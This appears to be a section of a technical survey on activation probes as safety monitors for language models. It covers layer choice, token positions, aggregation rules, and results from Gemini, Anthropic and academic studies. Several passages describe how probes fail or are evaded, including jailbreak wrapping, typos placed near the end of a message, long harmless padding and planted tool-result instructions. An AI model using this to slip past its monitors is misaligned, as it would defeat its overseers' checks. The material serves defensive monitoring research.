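Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the result. Suppose a probe on any of a model's 80 layers has a true AUROC of 0.90, and the test set is small enough that each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 80 measurements would average about 0.95. Errors at neighboring layers tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller. But even with the equivalent of ten independent measurements, the highest would average 0.93, while the chosen probe's true AUROC would still be 0.90.

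Kramár and colleagues measured how much choosing on test data understates a probe's error, though they chose among random seeds rather than layers. They trained each of ten probe designs from 100 seeds, which set the random starting point for training. When they chose each design's seed on validation data, the weighted test error averaged 0.041 across the designs. Choosing on the test data would have given an average of 0.028, about a third lower. It would also have moved one design from sixth place, with an error of 0.035, to second, with 0.018.

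Luck probably doesn't fully explain that gap. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led them to seeds closer to the best ones. Either way, a builder can't obtain the lower figure without having the test labels in advance.

The same caution applies to published results "at the best layer". Heidari and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of their six models, and they identify that layer from its test score. These results are good evidence that the models represent the property somewhere, but they overstate the AUROC someone would get if they had to pick the layer beforehand.

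### Predicting good layers with J-Lens loudness

A full sweep needs labels and a new set of probes for every target. Comparing token positions as well multiplies the number of probes by the number of positions. In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a shortcut called J-Lens loudness, which estimates, without labels or trained probes, where a property is readable.

The method builds on an older technique, the logit lens, which takes an activation from partway through the model and applies the conversion that normally turns the final activation into next-token probabilities. The results are often meaningless in early layers, because the numbers there aren't yet in the form that the conversion expects. The Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, first translates the activation into that form. For each layer ℓ, researchers measure how a small change in each number at that layer changes each number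 at the final layer. They average these measurements over many texts to get a matrix J̄_ℓ, and then compute

q = softmax(W · J̄_ℓ · a)

where a is the activation, W is the model's own conversion matrix, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The list q gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Roughly speaking, it shows which words the activation is pushing the model toward, either now or later in the text.

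To look for a property, the researchers draw up a list V of words associated with it. Loudness is the logarithm of the total probability on that list:

loudness = log Σ q_v, summed over all v in V

The loudness is −1.2 if the listed words have a combined probability of 0.30, and −4.6 if they have a combined probability of 0.01. The method picks the layer with the highest average loudness, then the loudest tokens at that layer.

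Dimofte and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The models had to reach a goal in walled grids of 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 cells, and wrote out their reasoning before each move. The word list for GPT-OSS-20B had 446 entries related to direction, including translations and arrows. To label a token, the researchers cut the reasoning off at that point and made the model choose a move. The probes then predicted the move from the activation at that token. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

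The researchers also ran a full sweep to check the method's choice of layer. These are the accuracies of linear probes on the loudest tokens:

| Model | Middle layer | Loudest layer | Best layer in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.798 (layer 12) | 0.800 (layer 15) | 0.818 (layer 17) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.499 (layer 20) | 0.506 (layer 27) | 0.506 (layers 19 and 27) |

Choosing by loudness gave a good layer in both models, but so did taking the middle layer. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not clearly better than that rule. They had fitted the lens at only nine layers of Qwen, so there were few to choose from.

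Loudness was more useful for finding tokens. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes on loud tokens were 0.12 to 0.16 more accurate than probes on random ones, and in Qwen the advantage reached 0.25. The pattern held after the researchers removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the method does more than find places where the model writes "left". It also held when the probes predicted which side of the model's position the goal was on, a label taken from the grid rather than the model's answer. Loudness measured with an unrelated list of words, about the grid's contents, did not predict accuracy on direction.

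The lens can't replace the probe, because when the researchers used it to guess the move directly, its accuracy at the layers with the strongest signal was close to chance (0.27 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.33 for Qwen).

Nobody has yet shown that loudness works for the targets of a safety monitor. The experiments cover one environment and one readable property. Linear probes could hardly read a second property, the layout of the grid, anywhere, so it could not serve as a test of the method. Dimofte and colleagues suspect that loudness suits narrow properties better than broad ones, so it may work less well for a target like deception. Words for "left" and "right" are easy to list, but it is hard to say which words a model would be inclined toward while it deceives someone. Fitting the lens also took most of the experiments' roughly 90 hours of GPU time. A team needs to do this only once per model,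 but for a single target, a sweep over a dozen layers may well take less compute.

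## Choosing the token positions to read

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices. The transcript contains the request, the model's written reasoning, a command that opens the mailbox, the emails it returns, more reasoning, the payment command and a final message to the user. A probe can read the activations at any of these tokens. Later tokens offer more evidence but leave less time to act, and the agent has already sent the payment by the time it writes the final message.

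| Position | Evidence available | Earliest action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The request, as far as the model has carried it forward | Before the response starts | Details that faded on the way, and everything the model does next |
| All prompt tokens | The request, piece by piece | Before the response starts | Whether the model will comply |
| Written reasoning | The request and the model's plan | Before the answer or action | Cases where the model answers without reasoning |
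| Response tokens | The help the model actually gives | Partway through the response | Harm in text the user already has |
| After a tool result, before the next action | The result and the model's first processing of it | Before the next command runs | Decisions that take shape while the model writes the command |
| Fixed text added at the end | Everything before it | Once the model has processed the added text | Whatever happens afterward |

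### Why a late token can summarize the prompt

The last token of the prompt is the cheapest choice, because the probe reads only one activation per request. In a chat model this token is usually a marker that closes the user's turn, so it is the same token every time. Its activation still carries information about the request because of attention, the part of each layer that mixes in earlier tokens. At position t, attention computes

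o_t = a_t1·v₁ + a_t2·v₂ + … + a_tt·v_t

where v_i is a list of numbers derived from the activation at position i, and the weights a_t1 to a_tt are positive and add up to 1. A word near the start of the prompt can reach the last token directly, if its weight is large, or through tokens in between over several layers.

At the last token before its response, the model is about to produce the first word. That word depends on what the user wants and on whether the model will refuse, so this token is a natural place to look for both.

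The activation is a fragile summary of the prompt because training shapes the attention weights to predict text, not to preserve information for a monitor. A detail with no bearing on the next few words may get little weight. The activation is also the same size whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million.

Doda (2026) found this fading in *Before the Last Token*, which tested last-token probes on three open models. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64 to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak prompts. Doda could locate the original request in the text of 279 missed prompts. In all of them, the same probe fired on the request's own tokens, but its score had fallen below the threshold by the last token.

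### How typos disturb a single position

A typo can also change the activation at the last token. When a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", the model still answers Paris, but the activation at the end of the user's turn points 44 degrees away from the one produced when the user types "France".

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced letters with their neighbors on the keyboard, and compared the activations at four depths in each model. At the affected token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length barely changed. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart in Llama. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

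The angle of such a rotation limits how much it can change a linear probe's score. If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ, it moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), and the probe's total s changes by at most that distance times the length of w. A rotation of 50 degrees moves the activation by 0.85R, and one of 5 degrees moves it by only 0.09R. In Llama, replacing the closing question mark with a slash rotated the activation at the end of the user's turn by 26 degrees, compared with about 5 degrees for a typo ten tokens earlier. A typo in the middle of a long message therefore does little harm to a probe on the last token, but an error in the final word or punctuation mark can do much more.

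To measure how this affects detection, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize malicious messages, such as unsafe requests and scams. They used about 168,000 examples from 29 public datasets and read Llama's last layer at the end of the user's turn. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of unedited malicious messages, but 85.4% after an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, though. Most scores hardly changed, but about one in twenty malicious messages scored at least 0.49 lower on the scale from 0 to 1.

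A more flexible classifier, a small neural network that read the same token, lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. Probes that read every token of the message lost 0.5 points or less. But when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, even the best of these probes lost nearly 4 points.

These edits were deliberately placed close to the probe as a stress test, so everyday typing would probably cause a drop of less than 12 points. The detection tests covered only one layer of one model. New kinds of text were a much bigger problem than typos. David and colleagues left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe caught an average of 38.9% of the malicious messages at a 1% false-positive rate, without any added typos.

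### Adding fixed text at the end

The disturbance fades with distance, so one remedy is to read further from it. David and colleagues added a neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at the end of that text. The serving software keeps the results computed for the message, runs the extra tokens, and then discards them. The model then responds to the original message, so the added text doesn't affect the response.

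A probe retrained at this position caught 99.3% of malicious messages without added typos and 98.7% of those with them. Training the original probe on messages with typos raised its detection rate only to 93.8%. The added text left about half as much disturbance when it was in a separate system message as when it was inside the user's message.

On one A100 GPU, processing the extra tokens took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. This is little time, but the monitor now needs computation that the model would not otherwise do.

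The added text can also be a question, such as whether the user is asking for something dangerous, which can lead the model to gather the relevant evidence at a known position. Probes for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave on a hidden cue, also use a fixed question, as does self-assessment, where the model answers in words. David and colleagues used a neutral text, so their results don't show whether a question would work better.

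### One token or an average

Another remedy is to average the scores of many tokens. Whether this helps depends on where the evidence is. Suppose k of n tokens carry a signal of size m, and every token's score also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average has a signal of km/n and noise of σ/√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

(m/σ) · k/√n

A single token that carries the signal has a signal-to-noise ratio of m/σ. Averaging over 16 tokens makes this ratio four times as large if all of them carry the signal, and a quarter as large if only one does. Averaging n tokens beats reading one that carries the signal when more than √n of them carry it, which is more than four in this example. Noise in neighboring tokens is rarely independent, so the real gains are smaller.

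In high-stakes conversations, the signs of risk can be spread over many sentences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B that averaged its scores across tokens reached an AUROC of 0.774 on real conversations from outside the training data, compared with 0.69 for probes on the last token.

For sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the order was reversed. The best last-token probe reached 0.879 on arithmetic claims, a subject it had not trained on, and the averaging probes came last. In one example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model's two possible replies differ only in their last word, "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan". Templated replies like these suit the last token unusually well. In a real conversation, a model might agree with the user's false claim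 in its first sentence and then write three paragraphs about something else.

The same experiments show why a builder also has to choose which tokens to exclude. Template markers, which are identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example and diluted the average. In the deception examples, a probe that read the system prompt could get a perfect score by recognizing the word "honest" or "deceptive".

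Heidari and colleagues used probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary use. Reading the last token worked for five of their six models, but for Nemotron3-49B it stayed near chance in all but the earliest layers. So they also averaged this model's scores over the whole prompt, and found that averaging is not a dependable fallback when the last token fails.

From the middle layers on, the averaged scores separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.3. Reversing the sign would not fix this on every benchmark, because the sign that worked for two of them was wrong for the third. A monitor calibrated on the first two would therefore do worse than guessing on the third.

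Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal over more tokens, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that averaging picks up topic and style, which differ between benchmarks.

### Scoring each prompt token separately

A monitor can also score every token and raise an alarm if any score is high. This would catch the requests whose signal had faded by the last token in Doda's tests. But when Doda ran the same probes at every position and took the highest score, the probes flagged every harmless prompt along with every jailbreak prompt. On Llama, the harmless prompts averaged 0.998 at their highest-scoring token and 0.229 at their last.

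Those probes were trained only on last tokens, so there was little reason to expect their scores to be meaningful at other positions. A probe that will read many positions needs training examples from all over the text. Even then, it may learn only vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that score every token and behave like keyword detectors, for example by flagging a discussion of strategy in a game.

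Doda did better by taking the order of the tokens into account. For each AI model, Doda fitted one small statistical model to how activations change over harmful messages and another to how they change over harmless ones, then checked which fitted a new message better. This method caught 97 to 98% of the jailbreak prompts. It falsely flagged 6 to 15% of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, compared with 23 to 36% for the last-token probes. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor, but the results show that the prompts contained usable evidence that the last-token probes missed.

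### Reasoning and response tokens

An input monitor gives the same result for a malware request whether the model then writes the malware or refuses. Only the tokens the model generates distinguish the two cases. Reasoning tokens come before the answer, so a monitor that reads them can stop a harmful answer before it begins. It can also raise false alarms, because a model may discuss a dangerous request at length while deciding to refuse it. Reasoning is often long, and J-Lens loudness is one possible way to find the informative tokens in it.

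Alfano and colleagues score all of these tokens with one probe but set separate thresholds for the user's text and the model's, because harmless text scores differently in the two. In one test case, a user tells an agent to destroy a company's billing records. The probe raises no alarm while the agent prepares by checking which machines it can reach. It then flags the order to destroy the records, the agent's reasoning about it, and the command.

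Their probe caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance. When they replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, most detections came during the request or the reasoning, before the answer began. Reading the response can still catch additional cases. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, for instance, describes a probe on the first response tokens that catches harmful answers that prompt-only monitors miss.

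The training labels also need to suit the positions being read. A label for a whole transcript indicates only that there is harm somewhere in it. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on such labels with probes trained on a label for each passage. In all three comparisons, probes trained on passage labels located the harm better, while those trained on transcript labels were better at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Passage labels are therefore the better choice for interrupting a model at the right moment, but transcript labels, which take less work to produce, may be better for picking out old transcripts to review.

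### Between a tool result and the next action

An agent's commands can do irreversible damage, so a monitor has to finish checking them before they run. A good position to read activations is just after a tool result, because the result may contain text written by an outsider.

Gao tested this position on Qwen2.5-7B with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The probe read layer 14 just after the agent received such a result and predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction. Gao tried reading the activation at the last token and averaging the activations over all tokens up to that point.

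The average reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases, it detected none of the 38 harmful ones, and the last token detected two. With a threshold meant to flag 10%, the average detected four and the last token 20, though the last token then flagged 18.7% of harmless cases. The average could have a high AUROC and still miss harmful cases because a strict threshold catches only those that score above nearly all the harmless ones.

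The sample is small, with 38 harmful cases against the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Still, neither reading came close to protecting this agent at a tolerable rate of false alarms. One possible reason is that a model may settle on an action only as it writes its reasoning or the command itself. A monitor could keep reading through those tokens while the system holds the command until the last score arrives, but Gao did not test this.

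### Inputs only or the whole exchange

In published work, Google and Anthropic stop reading at different points. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs to Gemini, including multi-turn conversations and prompts of up to about a million tokens, and named probes on outputs as future work. Cunningham and colleagues monitor the whole exchange.

Their main evidence for doing so comes from text classifiers, not probes. An earlier Anthropic system used one classifier for the input and another that read the output without the input. Anthropic replaced them with a single exchange classifier that reads the response together with the request, because a harmful response can look harmless without the request.

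Human red-teamers tried to get both systems to answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found 13 in the earlier system over 695,000 queries (0.01871 per thousand) and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries (0.00885 per thousand). The exchange classifier also refused 0.038% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the earlier system.

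The vulnerability rates are based on only 15 vulnerabilities across the two systems. If the systems were equally hard to break and the vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little. The exchange classifier checked outputs with a larger language model than the earlier system and cost about 50% more to run, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model. A later system that also read whole exchanges had 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, so the improvement is less likely to be due to luck.

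These results support reading the response in context, as Anthropic's later probe does at every token, but the figures don't carry over directly to activation monitors. A text classifier can be given a response without the request, whereas the activations a probe reads at every response token already depend on the request. A builder who extends a probe from the prompt to the response therefore gets exchange monitoring automatically. The figures also don't measure what a monitor loses by stopping at the prompt, since both of Anthropic's systems checked outputs.

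### Matching positions to purposes

These are reasonable starting points for four common purposes:

| Purpose | Tokens to read | When the verdict comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | All prompt tokens, or the end of an added fixed text | Before the response starts | Blocks requests the model would have refused or answered safely |
| Stopping a response | Every token of the request, reasoning and response | While the model is writing | The user may already have some harmful text unless the system holds it back |
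| Stopping an agent's action | The latest tool result, the reasoning after it and the full command | Before the command runs | Every command has to wait for its score |
| Reviewing afterward | The whole transcript, including tool results | After the task ends | Can't prevent the harm |

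## Combining token scores over a long transcript

A monitor that scores every token of a long transcript has to combine thousands of scores into one verdict, using what is called an aggregation rule. Most rules perform about equally well on short texts, but on very long ones a poor rule can make a good probe useless.

To compare the rules, suppose harmless tokens score −4 and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. (These are scores before the sigmoid, which would turn −4 into 0.018 and +6 into 0.998.) Transcript A has 100,000 tokens, including a harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens that each score +6. Transcript B is just as long and entirely harmless, but one token, perhaps the word "exploit" in a bug report, scores +5. A good rule should raise an alarm for A but not for B.

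### Means, maxima and moving averages

Let s_1 to s_n be the token scores and S the combined score. The mean is

S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

For A, the mean is (99,980 × (−4) + 20 × 6) / 100,000 = −3.998, so the monitor misses the harmful passage. The passage raises the mean by only 0.002. At these scores, more than 40% of the transcript would have to be harmful before the mean rose above 0. Averaging works well when the evidence runs through the whole text, but it fails on a short harmful request inside a large pasted codebase.

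The maximum goes to the other extreme:

S = max s_t, over all t

The maximum token score is +6 for A and +5 for B, so using it catches the attack and raises a false alarm. Harmless text can't dilute the maximum, but one odd token is enough to trigger an alert, and longer texts are more likely to contain such a token.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It averages the scores in every window of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

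r_t = (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t) / w

S = max r_t, over all t

With a window of ten tokens, A scores +6. The worst window in B scores (9 × (−4) + 5) / 10 = −3.1, so the rule gets both transcripts right. Five such stray tokens in one window would cause a false alarm, but fewer would not. A ten-token window also reflects more than ten tokens of text, because each activation depends on all the earlier text.

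The rule works only when suspicious scores cluster. If every tenth token of a harmful conversation scored +6 and the rest scored −4, no window would average above −3, however long the conversation was.

An exponential moving average (EMA) updates a running value at each token:

e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_(t−1), with e_0 = 0

S = max e_t, over all t

With α = 0.5, the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens hold 94% of the weight. In A, the running value climbs from −4 to almost +6 during the harmful passage. In B, it reaches 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = +0.5, which narrowly triggers a false alarm.

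| Rule | Transcript A (harmful) | Transcript B (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.998, missed | −4.000, correct |
| Maximum | +6, caught | +5, false alarm |
| Maximum of ten-token means | +6, caught | −3.1, correct |
| EMA with weight 0.5 | about +6, caught | +0.5, false alarm |

Cunningham and colleagues proposed EMA probes in their study of low-compute classifiers because the mean diluted the signal from short dangerous passages in long inputs. They chose a weight of 0.5 after preliminary experiments. Their version averages the scores after the sigmoid, which limits how much one token can change the average. A token with a total of +20 would raise the average of the raw totals in B to +8, but the average of the sigmoid scores only to 0.51.

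One study trained one kind of probe on the mean activation of each text and changed only the aggregation at test time, so the difference in results comes from the aggregation. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest text classifier in the study, which used about 0.6% as much computation as the largest. With an exponential moving average (EMA), it performed between classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much computation as the largest.

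### Softmax and attention weighting

A probe can also give some tokens more weight than others. Softmax weighting uses the scores themselves:

S = Σ e^(s_t/T)·s_t / Σ e^(s_t/T)

The temperature T sets how strongly high scores dominate. A very small T makes the result approach the maximum, and a very large T makes it approach the mean. With T = 1, A scores +4.2 and B scores −3.3, so both are classified correctly.

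But those verdicts depend on the length of the text. If A had a million tokens instead of 100,000, the same harmful passage would produce a score of −0.9, and the monitor would miss it. If B had only 1,000 tokens, its stray token would produce a score of +4.0 and cause a false alarm.

Attention weighting separates how much a token counts from what it contributes. The probe learns two lists of numbers, a query q for the first and a value v for the second:

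S = Σ e^(q·y_t)·(v·y_t) / Σ e^(q·y_t)

Here y_t is the activation at token t. In the Gemini probes, it first passes through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units. Most attention probes have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results. A separate query can give weight to words that establish the user's purpose, even when the words themselves are not suspicious.

Length causes the same trouble as with softmax weighting. Suppose the harmful tokens' values of q·y_t exceed the harmless tokens' by a gap g. Then k harmful tokens outweigh n harmless ones only if

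k·e^g > n, or g > ln(n/k)

Twenty harmful tokens need a gap of 5.5 to outweigh 5,000 harmless ones and a gap of 10.8 to outweigh a million. Training a probe on short texts does little to push it toward the larger gap.

Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe doesn't have to recompute the whole sum whenever a token arrives. For each head, it can keep a running result R and a running sum Z of the terms e^(q·y_t), and update them:

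Z_t = Z_(t−1) + e^(q·y_t)

β_t = e^(q·y_t) / Z_t

R_t = R_(t−1) + β_t·(v·y_t − R_(t−1))

This update has the same form as an EMA, except that the weight β_t of the new token varies. Z grows with every token, so β_t tends to shrink as the text gets longer. An attack at the end of a long prompt may therefore barely change the result.

### MultiMax and Gemini's rolling attention

Kramár and colleagues developed two rules that harmless text can't dilute. MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

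S = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Each head contributes its highest value, and these values can come from different tokens. As with an ordinary maximum, one stray token can distort the result, and more heads can make this worse because each can take its value from a different stray token.

The rule they selected for further experiments applies attention inside short windows and then takes the highest window. For one head and a window of ten tokens:

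r_t = Σ e^(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j), with j running from t−9 to t

S = max r_t, over all t

The probe has ten heads by default. A harmful token is weighted only against the other nine tokens in its window, so the length of the rest of the prompt doesn't affect its weight.

The window may not protect against stray tokens as a plain rolling mean does. If the probe weighted tokens by their scores, so that q·y_t equaled s_t, the stray token in B would take 99.9% of the weight in its window, and the window would score almost +5, about the same as taking the maximum. Whether this happens depends on the q learned in training.

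### The long-context test on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues trained each design on the short cybersecurity examples described earlier and tested it on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make harmless long prompts, they took coding requests from user traffic, asked Gemini to recall related GitHub repositories, and placed the code before or after the request. They made the attacks similarly, putting a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They excluded long attacks whose requests matched the short training data, which left 436 of the 2,147 long attacks.

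The long attacks are therefore short requests surrounded by a lot of code, and averaging the token scores works worst on this kind of text. These attacks aren't a good model of an agent session in which harm builds up over hours.

Each probe also needs a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimized a weighted error on validation data:

weighted error = Σ w_i·error_i / Σ w_i

Each error_i is the false-positive or false-negative rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The validation sets for this step contained only short texts, so the same threshold had to be used on long ones. As in the earlier seed comparison, each design's result comes from the seed, out of 100, that performed best on validation data.

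The table shows results on the long prompts and on harmless multi-turn security conversations. The last column is the weighted error over all nine test sets, which also include jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
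| Plain attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.84% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 2.04% |

The mean and plain attention missed most long attacks, as expected from their formulas. Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that attention triggers too often on long inputs, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed 87.88% of attacks.

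The EMA probe found nearly all the long attacks but was unusable on security conversations. The published rates for those conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 of them and that the probe flagged 46. One likely reason is that the probe was trained on averages. A linear probe trained this way can give a word like "exploit" a high score as long as the rest of the text brings the average down, and an EMA with a weight of 0.5 then reacts to that word. Kramár and colleagues' formula also averages raw totals, without the cap that the sigmoid provides in Cunningham and colleagues' version.

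MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack by flagging almost everything. The version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, still more than six times the rate of rolling attention. Swapping the rule after training can be equally harmful. A probe trained with plain attention but tested with MultiMax flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

Rolling attention was the only one of these probe designs with low error rates on both kinds of long prompt. It had more trouble with attacks that build up over several turns, missing 26.25% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. Each window covers the scores of only ten tokens, so the rule can't add up weak signs from different turns unless the model's activations already combine them.

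### How firm the ranking is

The broad result holds up across random seeds. Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds of each probe design, picked the best seed by validation error and compared test errors. Rolling attention had lower test error than both linear probes in every resample, and lower than plain attention in more than 99.6% of them.

The best designs are hard to rank reliably. A version that trained with rolling attention but used MultiMax at test time had a lower test error than the selected probe, 2.50% against 2.64%. The selected probe did better in 48% of resampled comparisons. It was preferred because the other version's results varied much more between seeds.

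The error bars are wide. For probes, they show how much the result would change with another 100 seeds, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples. A full comparison would need both sources of uncertainty for every monitor, especially since one test set has only a few dozen examples.

The published miss and false-alarm rates reproduce the reported test errors if a missed attack has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's test error would be about 4.2% instead of 2.64%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the miss and false-alarm rates themselves, which are more informative than the weighted total.

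Kramár and colleagues also report results from an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks less, which favors higher thresholds. Under that weighting, the selected probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts. The plain attention probe missed 92.21% of those attacks, and the EMA probe still flagged 67.21% of the multi-turn hard negatives. So the main failures don't depend on one choice of threshold.

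Choosing a good design mattered more than choosing a good seed. Using the seed with the best validation error instead of a design's median seed lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Switching from the linear mean to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points when both used their median seeds.

### Training on long texts

A plain attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. When Kramár and colleagues added long texts to the training data, the attention probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. Its weighted test error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.64%.

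Training on long prompts works because small attention weights add up. If a prompt contains a million harmless tokens, a small weight on each produces a large total, and the training loss rises whenever that total makes the probe miss an attack. Training therefore increases the gap g to the size that long prompts require. The probe trained on short prompts failed because of its training data, not because it lacked capacity.

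But training cost 22 times as much. The activations for the long dataset don't fit in the training chips' memory, even on a large cluster, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The team had to write its own loading system, mix short and long texts in a fixed rotation so that the training data didn't drift within a pass, and use smaller batches. These optimizations increased the chips' utilization about fivefold.

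Only training the probe takes extra resources; running it does not. A company that trains one probe for a widely used model might readily accept this, since even a resource-intensive probe needs little compared with the model. The extra training matters more to a team that wants to compare many designs or retrain often as new attacks appear. Such a team could use rolling attention, which reached nearly the same accuracy when trained only on short texts.

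A team that trains a monitor on short texts should also test it on long ones. A simple check is to take harmful requests that the monitor catches, surround them with more and more harmless text, and record the length at which the monitor starts to miss them. Running the monitor on the same harmless text without the requests shows whether false alarms increase with length.

### An automated search for better rules

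Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to design the aggregation. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. Starting from an attention probe, the system generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

An early result was essentially MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design was more complicated. It computes several features u_t at each token, multiplies each by a learned gate that can strengthen or weaken it, and then combines the highest and lowest values over the whole text:

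S = w·[max_t u_t, −min_t u_t]

The minimum lets the probe also use an unusually low value as evidence, whereas MultiMax uses only high values. Extra penalties in training keep the weights small and discourage features that duplicate one another.

The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts, with a weighted test error of 2.53%. It performed about as well as the human-designed rolling attention probe, and each did better in about half of the resampled comparisons. But it was more sensitive to the threshold. Under the weighting that counted missed attacks less, its miss rate on long attacks rose to 30.30%, three times that of rolling attention.

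The comparison also favors AlphaEvolve because the score that guided its search included errors on some long prompts, even though its candidates trained on short texts. Its success on long prompts is therefore weaker evidence of generalization from short ones. Kramár and colleagues think the contamination was minor, because they retrained the design on their final data and found that it also did well on another model with different tasks.

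Some of the search's apparent progress was luck, because it kept the best of thousands of noisy results. The researchers reduced this effect by testing each design with several seeds, but the final probes still improved on plain attention by less than the search's scores suggested.

### Where averages and plain attention do better

Rules that pick out a short passage work well on Gemini's long prompts, but on other tasks they discard useful evidence. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared aggregation rules for their high-stakes probe and got the best results from the mean, softmax weighting and attention. The maximum, the last token and the maximum of rolling means all did worse. The researchers suggest that these rules use too few tokens to capture what is at stake in a conversation.

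That fits the earlier result that averaging over tokens beat using only the last one on high-stakes conversations. The texts were also short, so there was little harmless material to dilute the average.

Kramár and colleagues found something similar when they tested their designs on Gemma 2 9B with public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news topics, where the test texts came from the same source as the training texts. Plain attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 over nine datasets, equal to the final AlphaEvolve design and slightly above rolling attention at 0.979. When the texts a probe monitors are similar in length and style to its training texts, its learned attention weights remain suitable and it can use the whole text. However, plain attention's advantage over rolling attention is small compared with what it loses on million-token prompts.

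Gemini's rule also did poorly in a separate test on shorter texts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compares it with two rules based on 16-token rolling means, using requests about chemical weapons. The first rule gives most of the weight in training to the highest-scoring windows. The second, called top-K pooling, averages the K highest window means:

S = (r_(1) + r_(2) + … + r_(K)) / K

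where r_(1) is the highest window mean, r_(2) the second highest, and K is 8. The researchers use this rule during training. In use, the probe smooths its window means with an EMA that gives each new value a weight of 0.1, so it forgets much more slowly than one with a weight of 0.5.

They measured log-space AUROC, a variant that gives more emphasis to low false-positive rates, here as a percentage:

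| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's rolling attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| 16-token rolling mean | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Top-K pooling | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

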